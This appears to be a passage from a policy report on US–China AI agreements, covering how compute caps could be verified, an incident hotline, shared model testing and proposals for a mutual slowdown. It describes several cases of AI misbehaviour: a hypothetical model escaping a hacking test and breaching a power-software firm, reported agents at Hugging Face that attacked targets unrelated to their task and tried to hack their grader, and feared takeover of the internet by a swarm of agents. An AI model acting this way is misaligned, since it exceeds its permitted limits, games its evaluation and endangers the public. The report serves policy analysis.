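Bengio and colleagues cite projections that training methods will become two to six times more efficient each year. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability would then fall by the same factor each year. The next table applies the twofold and sixfold rates to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today and shows how many chips of the same kind could train an equally capable model in 290 days.

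| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 1 | 1.7–5 × 10²⁵ | 1,700–5,000 | 1.7–5 MW |
| 2 | 2.8–25 × 10²⁴ | 280–2,500 | 0.3–2.5 MW |
| 3 | 4.6–125 × 10²³ | 46–1,250 | 0.05–1.3 MW |

If the cluster needed for a given set of abilities were just large enough for satellites to recognize at the start, it would be too small to recognize within a year, even at the slower rate. To keep those abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit by a factor of at least eight over three years, and perhaps by more than 200. Faster chips would shrink the necessary cluster further.

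Negotiators could start with a low limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which 100 of these chips could reach in 290 days. A limit this low would require inspectors to monitor small clusters from the beginning. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to prepare defenses before dangerous abilities spread.

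*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that even if both countries stop training stronger models, they may keep installing chips, which would make a later breakout faster. In its illustrative example, a country that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had stopped. If compute doubles every six months, that country would need only 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

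A treaty is stable only if each side can respond in time when the other breaks out, so a faster breakout requires more monitoring. Under Gan's assumed costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from working at all. These figures illustrate the problem and do not predict how long a real pause would last. Gan also leaves out the harm from revealing secrets, which could make the agreement fail sooner. Governments could gain time by slowing chip production as well as model training, but that would also restrict ordinary uses of AI.

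### What a limit on large training runs would miss

Small data centers could become a serious gap in verification even before algorithms improve much further. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to rely more on tracking chips and on human sources, because looking for one very large building would no longer be enough.

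A limit on new training also leaves existing models in use. Running a model generally takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. Baker and colleagues designed most of their methods to detect thousands of chips running for months, so a small group using an existing model could escape notice.

Researchers can also make progress without a large training run. Small experiments might produce a new algorithm that lets a later run achieve much more with the same compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research. The paper notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors might be able to monitor both the compute and the people. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which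 would make monitoring people less useful and monitoring chips more important.

Finally, a developer can improve a model already in use by giving it more computing time for each answer, connecting it to better tools or letting it learn from its work. A cap on training runs may not cover any of this. To check for such improvements, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary use, which involves customers' private data. Training can also be difficult to tell from use, because some kinds of training consist largely of a model producing answers, as it does for customers. Baker and colleagues think power readings might roughly separate the two but are too coarse for enforcing detailed rules.

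### What the two governments could verify now

The two governments could already use satellites, sales records and intelligence to check, with fair confidence, whether the other was complying with a ban on new data centers of 100,000 or more chips. They could also confirm that a declared data center had shut down. That would be much easier than verifying a slowdown that let the same chips keep serving customers, which would require knowing what the chips were computing. Neither check would rule out a smaller hidden site.

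A cap on individual training runs would take years to prepare if ordinary use continued, as would mandatory tests of every frontier model. Both need reliable recording devices and a shared data center for confidential tests. For now, each side would have to rely heavily on whistleblowers and spies, which might be enough for a temporary agreement with modest stakes. Relying on them would be a weak basis for a long pause if either side expected a successful cheater to gain a lasting advantage.

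Neither government appears to have published a budget for verifying AI agreements. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, say that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology. They want the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US National Science Foundation to start programs, and propose a consortium of government, companies and charities. The institute also recommends using the official US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures, but all of these are still proposals.

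The known funding for verification is small and comes mostly from charities. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices, and another $2–10 million that a charity expected to give for work on AI hardware, only part of it for verification. A single rack of advanced AI equipment can cost more than $3 million, so the combined total would buy only two to four racks.

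Experts from the two countries, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the American scholar Jeffrey Ding, have at least begun to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification. Their work could help the governments agree on what to build, but the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind would require far more money and engineers than the field has now.

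## Which limited agreements are within reach?

The United States and China could probably set up a working incident channel and regularly exchange testing methods within a year or two, since neither requires anyone to count chips or slow down. They could also promise to keep AI out of biological weapons, nuclear command systems and banks, but those promises would be harder to check. Keeping dangerous models away from criminals would be the hardest, because anyone can download most of China's best models.

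Most American scholars who want such agreements would separate them from the wider rivalry. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel." Each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two meet to compare methods. Binding agreements would be a bonus. His Carnegie colleague Scott Singer (2026) takes a similar view in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* and rejects any deal that trades chips for safety, as do MacCarthy and Schonander at Brookings.

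Sheehan's reason is that safety is a complex problem that keeps changing, so a government that worked on it only as a concession would do it badly. That is convincing for research and testing, but less so for a simple promise, such as waiting three months before publishing a model, which a government could keep even if it had agreed grudgingly.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to rank the risks together and recognize each other's red lines on national security. Xiao would go further than the two Brookings writers, who want to leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more.

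### A working incident channel

A good communication channel would give both governments more time, which could stop one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. Their existing lines are poor. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the two defense ministries need 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

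American officials worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that Washington would use an admission of failure to justify more sanctions.

The September agreement does not define "incident". Elmgren and Koh suggest defining it as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The governments would have to write down more than this definition, as a hypothetical case shows.

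Suppose that at 1 a.m. on a Saturday in January, an American company finds that an unreleased model has escaped from a hacking test. The model has broken into a firm that makes software for power companies, including some in southern China, where it is 2 p.m.

| Time in Washington | What happens | What the governments must have settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | The company discovers the escape | Whether it must tell Washington, and how soon |
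| 1:20 | Officials learn that Chinese networks may be affected | Whether a suspicion is enough for an alert |
| 1:30 | Washington sends the alert | Who answers in Beijing, in which language, and how fast |
| 1:40 | A Chinese grid operator sees an intruder using American addresses | How the alert reaches its engineers |
| 2:00 | Chinese leaders consider a response | What each side will do, or hold off doing, after an alert |
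| Later weeks | Experts compare records | Who takes part and what they may ask |

The first row may be the most difficult. People often suggest copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which exchange notices about arms treaties around the clock. But those notices concern weapons that the governments own. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that private companies build frontier models, that the US regulates them lightly, and that some recent break-ins became known only because companies reported them. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents to the state government, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Under those rules, Washington might hear of the escape long after the Chinese engineers did.

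Elmgren and Koh's definition would also be hard to apply at 1:20, because nobody would yet know whether the grid was in danger. A better trigger would be something the sender can observe, such as a model acting outside its permitted environment and possibly reaching a network in the other country. That would cause some false alarms, but Elmgren and Koh want staff to use the channel routinely anyway, so that it works in an emergency.

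The alert should follow a fixed form. It could list the addresses the model was using, how it got in, and whether the company had shut it down, without describing the model's design. Chinese engineers would need to check this against their own records, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. If the intrusion stopped when the company said it had cut the power, the American account would be much more believable.

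The two governments could agree that, in the hour after an alert, the receiver will reply, isolate its own systems first, and give notice before acting on the other's networks. They could also agree that an alert is not an admission of legal fault. Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary, so nobody could enforce these rules, but officials who had practiced them would be less likely to improvise.

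In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding a joint review after each incident. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think the agreement shows that such talks can last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

Experts disagree about which agencies should run a US–China AI hotline. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies, because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first when relations sour. They suggest the State Department and the testing center CAISI on the American side, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline. He fears that one country's automated defenses could respond to suspicious activity and the other could mistake the response for an attack,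 according to *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The two proposals address different accidents, so the governments may need both lines and a rule for passing messages between them.

They should also decide whether the channel covers other countries' models. Lawfare describes a hypothetical case in which a model from a civilian laboratory in a third country begins gathering resources on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. Bessent has spoken of warnings about each government's own models, which would not cover this case.

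Either government could test an incident hotline by sending a practice alert and timing the reply, but it could not check whether the other was reporting every incident.

### Comparing tests before release

Bessent expects the official dialogue to cover how to assess models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Americans would gain safer Chinese models, which matters because many people outside China use them. Chinese researchers would gain from American work on model assessment, a field that Sheehan says is better established in the United States. He thinks Americans could also learn from China's system of registering and testing models, though not from its censorship.

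The two sides may be closer on testing methods than their politics suggest. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's.

Both fear teaching a rival to build something dangerous. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to agree on a list of permitted subjects. Singer would include how to organize a red team, but exclude specialist knowledge in fields such as biology and the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data. He also wants AI companies to advise American officials on what to hold back, and officials to keep the companies' own interests in mind.

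Each side could test whether a method it received was useful by trying it on an open-weight model, but could not tell whether the other side used the method on its secret models. Sheehan thinks the conversation would provide some evidence, because it soon becomes clear whether officials who say they take a danger seriously have thought about how to test for it.

Suspicion over security could still disrupt the exchange. CISS at Tsinghua reports that Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and considered extra reviews of Chinese models. It also reports that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude and that Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. If every reported flaw becomes grounds for a ban, neither side has much reason to disclose the flaws it finds.

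### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

Criminals can get a dangerous model by stealing its weights, by deceiving the company that sells access to it, or by downloading it. Governments could most easily cooperate against fraudulent customers, because companies and police already look for them. Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against telecom and online fraud had produced good results, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The officials who do that work could also exchange the account details and methods of gangs that use AI. They would need to list the crimes covered, so that Beijing could not use the agreement to pursue dissidents abroad.

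Theft of model weights is more awkward to negotiate over, because each government suspects the other of stealing them. They could agree on general standards for guarding weights, but neither would want to explain exactly how its own companies' security works.

Open-weight models are the largest gap, because they can be downloaded without being stolen and users can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both countries to study how to secure these models, but advise Washington not to press China to restrict them. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the Trump administration's Action Plan praises open models for their "geostrategic value."

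Their advice would keep the talks going but leave out the measure most likely to work. The two governments could instead agree that defenders would get any model above a certain level of hacking skill some months before its weights were published online. The scientists who met in London in April proposed something similar. Such a rule would be unusually easy to check, because anyone could see when the weights were published and test them.

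China would give up more than the United States under such an agreement, because Chinese companies publish more of their best models. Beijing might accept it if Chinese banks and power companies were among the defenders given early access to American models, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider such access too controversial even to discuss. Bessent doesn't seem to be seeking a bargain. After the Shenzhen summit, he said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, AsiaOne reported.

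### Biological weapons

Neither government would gain if a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic. Both have already joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so a new agreement would add duties for AI developers. They might have to test models for this danger before release, train them to refuse requests for help, and keep the most sensitive material out of the training data, as China's safety framework recommends.

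Refusals are easy to check on a public model. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing to help make biological weapons. If a model had a 1% chance of failing to refuse each request, 300 independent requests would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But at that rate, a terrorist who tried 100 different wordings would have a 63% chance of getting an answer, and someone who had downloaded the model could train it to stop refusing altogether.

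Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data would be safer but harder for inspectors to confirm, and developers might fear that it would make the model less useful in medicine. The negotiators would also have to keep the test questions secret, because a terrorist could learn from a good set what to ask.

Singer adds that some of the best protections are outside the model, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, and that these must be global. None of this would reveal a secret government weapons program, so the agreement would protect the two countries from terrorists but not from each other.

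### Nuclear command systems and banks

In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue proposed rules on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to launch such attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its orders, and the victim might not be able to tell that the attack was unintended. Jiang, the other participant, would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and health care.

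The danger is real because a nuclear power that could not see what was happening might think a first strike was under way. Al-Sayed also notes that American policy allows a nuclear response to some devastating non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. Generals on both sides would still fear giving up a weapon they might need in a war.

Sisson's rule would restrict them little, because a person could still order the attack. A violation would also be almost impossible to prove, because investigators can sometimes trace an attack to a government but can rarely find out whether an officer or a machine started it. A ban on attacking a particular target, whoever gave the order, would be easier to verify, but agreement on it would be harder to reach.

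An agreement to protect financial institutions may be a better starting point than one to protect nuclear command systems. To protect nuclear command systems, each government would have to identify the computers they run on, which would give the other a list of targets. The central banks, stock exchanges and clearing houses are already publicly known. Singer notes that Bessent has warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart both deal with economic policy.

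The text would have to say whether spying on a bank counted as an attack, because an intruder who copies files could also be preparing to delete them. Beijing might also ask whether American financial sanctions counted. As with the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, compliance would depend on each side's ability to identify and punish attackers.

### People in military decisions

Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xinhua's account of their meeting quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

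A recent near miss suggests that requiring a person to be involved is too weak a rule. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated among American forces falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, adds that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

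People were involved throughout, from the analyst who used the model to the officers who acted on the result. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can speed up a crisis, flood leaders with information and make human blind spots worse.

Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control," so that they don't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. A useful definition would cover the intelligence behind a military action as well as the order to act. It might require forces to label AI-written intelligence and, before acting on it against the other country's ships or aircraft, to confirm it with a source that did not use AI. This would help protect both sides from a war neither wanted, but each would fear losing seconds to an enemy that ignored the rule, so they would probably exempt missile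 defense.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that limits on AI in nuclear systems would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. But it argues that countries can reduce the risk on their own by using AI where the stakes are low, people have time to review the results, and operators can isolate a system that fails. This may be why military rules are easier to agree on than they look. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that the two sides could take steps to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation. A Chinese commentary in China-US Focus argues that the two countries should work together to prevent a loss of control over military AI.

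### Two countries or many?

Several wider forums discuss the same dangers, but they have produced mostly declarations and reports.

| Forum | What it has produced | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | A 40-member panel to summarize the evidence each year, and yearly meetings of governments | Voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 | Voted for it |
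| AI summits, since 2023 | Declarations, company pledges and Bengio's safety report | Signed the 2023 and 2026 declarations but not the 2025 one | Signed all three |
| Military AI conferences (REAIM), since 2023 | Voluntary principles | Signed in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026 | Signed only in 2023 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement, in July 2026 | Not a member | Founder and host |

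The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can describe risks but can't tell governments what to do. The United States still opposed it, and lost the vote on the panel's members by 117 to two. Al-Sayed writes that in September 2026, while diplomats at the General Assembly were calling for controls on rogue AI, the Trump administration was criticizing AI developers for what it called "globalist governance" proposals.

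The AI summits have been more useful. The Bletchley meeting in 2023 led to a common account of the evidence. The Seoul meeting in 2024 led to the first broad safety pledges by companies. Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 gave more attention to AI's economic benefits.

Discussions of military AI have moved slowly. The REAIM conferences in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña have tried to define responsible military use, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed its declaration. A UN expert group has discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. According to SIPRI, the group has agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but it is still debating whether new rules are necessary. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI asked governments to submit their views for a report (Afina and Paoli 2025).

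China's new organization has another purpose. Asia Times counts 28 partner countries, mostly in the Global South, which may want access to cheap AI more than limits on it. The columnist Chen Xia accuses Washington of using the bilateral talks to write global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage, and says China wants only a fairer voice. An American official could make a similar accusation about the new organization, since China founded and hosts it. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the talks between Washington and Beijing separate from both this organization and a US-led coalition, an idea raised at the G7.

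They are right about the incident channel and the tests. Two governments can agree on a format for alerts faster than 100 can, and they would share less with other countries present. But an agreement between the two can't secure a laboratory in a third country or make that country's police look for terrorists. Measures against biological weapons and criminals would eventually need every country to take part, and Singer thinks an understanding between Washington and Beijing has to come first.

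### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

The nuclear pledge of 2024 gives some support to the view that unofficial talks can lead to official agreements. According to Brookings, participants in its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua had already found that both sides wanted humans to control nuclear launches. Biden and Xi then endorsed the principle, after what CNAS calls a year of grinding diplomacy. If Bessent is right about Shenzhen, Trump and Xi extended it to other military action two years later, but the pledge is still no easier to check.

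Some advocates hope for much more. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research could create the conditions for keeping AI under human control. Sheehan is more cautious, and thinks modest talks could lay a foundation but admits they may not be enough if the technology moves quickly.

The slow pace of negotiation is a serious objection. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. Trump and Xi agreed to open an incident channel 34 months later, in September 2026, after several generations of frontier models had been released and superseded. At that pace, a limit on training would arrive far too late for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

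Small agreements can also take the place of larger ones by making people feel safer. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and the two superpowers then conducted more tests underground than they had conducted in total before it. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force. Al-Sayed sees a similar danger in an AI hotline, which could draw attention away from the companies responsible for AI failures. She considers a hotline pointless unless governments also regulate those companies.

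Whether an AI agreement helps or distracts probably depends on what it produces. Each side can interpret a declaration about human control as it likes. Exchanging tests produces methods that inspectors would need if the two countries ever limited what models could do. An incident channel with joint reviews would produce a record of accidents examined by experts from both countries. If those accidents became more serious, the record could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which inspections alone could not do.

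## What would a mutual slowdown require?

A mutual slowdown would require the US and Chinese governments to fear the technology enough to give something up. They would also need terms that did not leave either country permanently behind, a way to catch cheating quickly, legal power over their own companies, and some influence over other countries with AI chips. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slower pace, and both governments dismissed the idea within days. By December China had most of the legal power it would need, while members of the US Congress were still drafting legislation to grant it, but neither government had shown any wish to use such power to slow AI development.

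### The companies ask for a slower pace

The pressure began with employees. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. On September 9, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." His post, reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), had 170 million views within days.

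*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since about the summer, AI has been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and progress could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. The second is July's break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents there as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed its own members for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

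Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee to check its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because the law restricts such agreements between competitors. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as calling for a US–China "speed limit" on AI development. At a minimum, Amodei wants the two governments to promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

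Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right," according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also suggested to *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The head of Google DeepMind supported the call too, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

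### Two replies on September 14

Trump answered on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," which he said America already had. He added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and told critics of AI to beware (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Around the same time, he phoned Huang, who was on stage and put him on speaker. Trump told the crowd that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress.

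The Chinese foreign ministry replied the same day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) notes that Amodei had called a Chinese advantage in AI a risk to American national security.

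The proposal understandably looked like containment to China. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI." On the day his essay appeared, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. The company had already argued in its paper on 2028 that Anthropic and other American developers owe their lead partly to export controls. A Chinese official who read all this could conclude that China was supposed to slow down while the United States kept its lead and the controls that protect it.

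George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and will not ask America's permission to speed up or slow down. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the essay "self-serving editorializing" by a company whose lead was vanishing. Both governments were still willing to talk. Paul Triolo said that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries hadn't yet agreed on basics such as which models to test and how.

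Suspicion about motives was also common in the United States. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but opposes letting the industry regulate itself. It notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

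A leader benefits from rules that preserve everyone's relative position, but its rivals may also benefit if the rules slow the leader down. Musk had a further interest, because Anthropic rents a great deal of data center capacity from his company. Huang, on the other side, sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. These interests are a good reason to judge the companies' sincerity by their actions. Admitting outside evaluators reduces Anthropic's secrecy somewhat but barely slows it down, so it is only modest evidence of sincerity.

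*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves." The White House thus adopted something like Amodei's first step without making it compulsory, and left the pace of development to the companies.

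### How much time could a slower pace buy?

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for American law. One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

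Suppose a company takes six months to develop each model and then waits 90 days. If it got nothing useful done during the wait, each cycle would take nine months instead of six. If AI later cut development to one month, each cycle would take four months instead of one. The rule would therefore slow a company most when its AI was speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

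In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model while they waited. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
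| Waiting 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting 14 days, which Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they assume the rule covers every improvement to a model. Lifland also estimates that postponing a pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

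Whether the United States needs China's agreement depends mainly on how long safety work takes. If American models are four to eight months ahead and Chinese companies keep going at full speed, American companies can delay by only four to eight months before they lose the lead. Amodei's "year or two" is already longer than that. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants an international deal. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown might be enough.

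The lead might last a little longer than this arithmetic suggests, because Chinese companies learn from American models, so slowing American development could slow them too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as one reason to start with American regulation and try to extend it abroad later. But this effect could not make a lead of months last for many years, especially if Chinese labs are learning to automate their own research.

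### A speed limit or a ceiling?

Limiting the speed of AI progress would keep the trailing country behind, while capping the level of capability would let it catch up. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries agree to improve their models at half speed. China would need 14 months to reach the present American level, and it would stay 14 months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If both instead agreed not to go beyond the present American level, China could catch up in seven months.

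Beijing should therefore prefer a ceiling, while Washington should prefer a speed limit. Amodei wants both a speed limit and continued export controls, each of which would help preserve the American lead. The two governments could compromise by letting China go faster than the United States until the gap narrowed to an agreed size. Washington would have to accept a smaller lead, but it would be assured that the lead would not disappear suddenly.

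Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that Beijing won't sign a deal that makes it permanently second, and wants Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to bring Beijing to a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious place to apply pressure. The threat would be most useful if American officials also said what would end it, because otherwise Chinese officials would have no reason to think an agreement would bring relief.

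### Caps on compute

Lifland thinks limiting the compute that companies use for AI research is more promising than letting them proceed once they have shown that a model is safe. Safety is hard to judge while the science of measuring risk is so immature.

A cap must be strict to have much effect, because training methods also improve. Suppose that without an agreement, the largest training runs would use four times as much compute each year as the year before, and better methods would get three times as much out of the same compute. Effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods, would then grow 12-fold a year. The table measures the speed of progress by the logarithm of this yearly growth factor, so each doubling counts equally.

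| Rule for the largest training runs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Speed compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 times | 100% |
| May double each year | 6 times | 72% |
| Frozen at the present size | 3 times | 44% |
| Must halve each year | 1.5 times | 16% |
| Must fall to a third each year | None | 0% |

Freezing the size of the largest runs would thus leave progress at nearly half its former speed. This is the main argument for capping all research compute. Researchers discover better methods by running experiments, so limiting experiments too would slow the threefold gain in efficiency as well as the growth in training runs. But this broader cap would be harder to check, because data centers use the same chips to run experiments and to serve customers. A company could also get more out of its allowance by using AI to choose better experiments.

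### Steps that each side can take back

Governments can also restrain themselves in parallel, each continuing only while the other does. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and from its ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises. But the two countries removed thousands of weapons from service in far less time than a treaty would have taken to negotiate.

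A mutual slowdown might start with a 30-day wait before companies in either country use a new model for research. After three months, each government would decide whether the other's evidence of compliance was good enough to extend the wait to 60 days. Both countries could also delay the publication of powerful open-weight models, and each could easily see if the other published one early.

Short steps limit the loss from being deceived. If both countries promised to work at half speed for three months and China secretly continued at full speed, it would gain six weeks. An American government with a lead of several months could absorb that loss and return to full speed. The same deception over two years would gain China a full year and put it ahead. In the repeated game, short steps also keep the temptation to cheat small in each round.

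Some steps can't be undone, however. Nobody can recall published weights, and a company can't make a rival forget an algorithm that the rival's inspectors have seen. Staff and investors may also leave a company during a long slowdown, which worries American companies in particular. And if AI comes close to giving its owner a decisive advantage, cheating in a single round could suddenly become very valuable.

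Lifland wants a more drastic start, with the United States pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would be giving something up, but it would lose part of a short lead before anyone knew whether Beijing would respond. Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable.

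### A halt led by both countries

The most detailed plan for stopping comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Its proposed agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would create a coalition led by the United States and China and open to other countries. Members would keep using existing AI but stop developing more dangerous systems until they knew how to do so safely.

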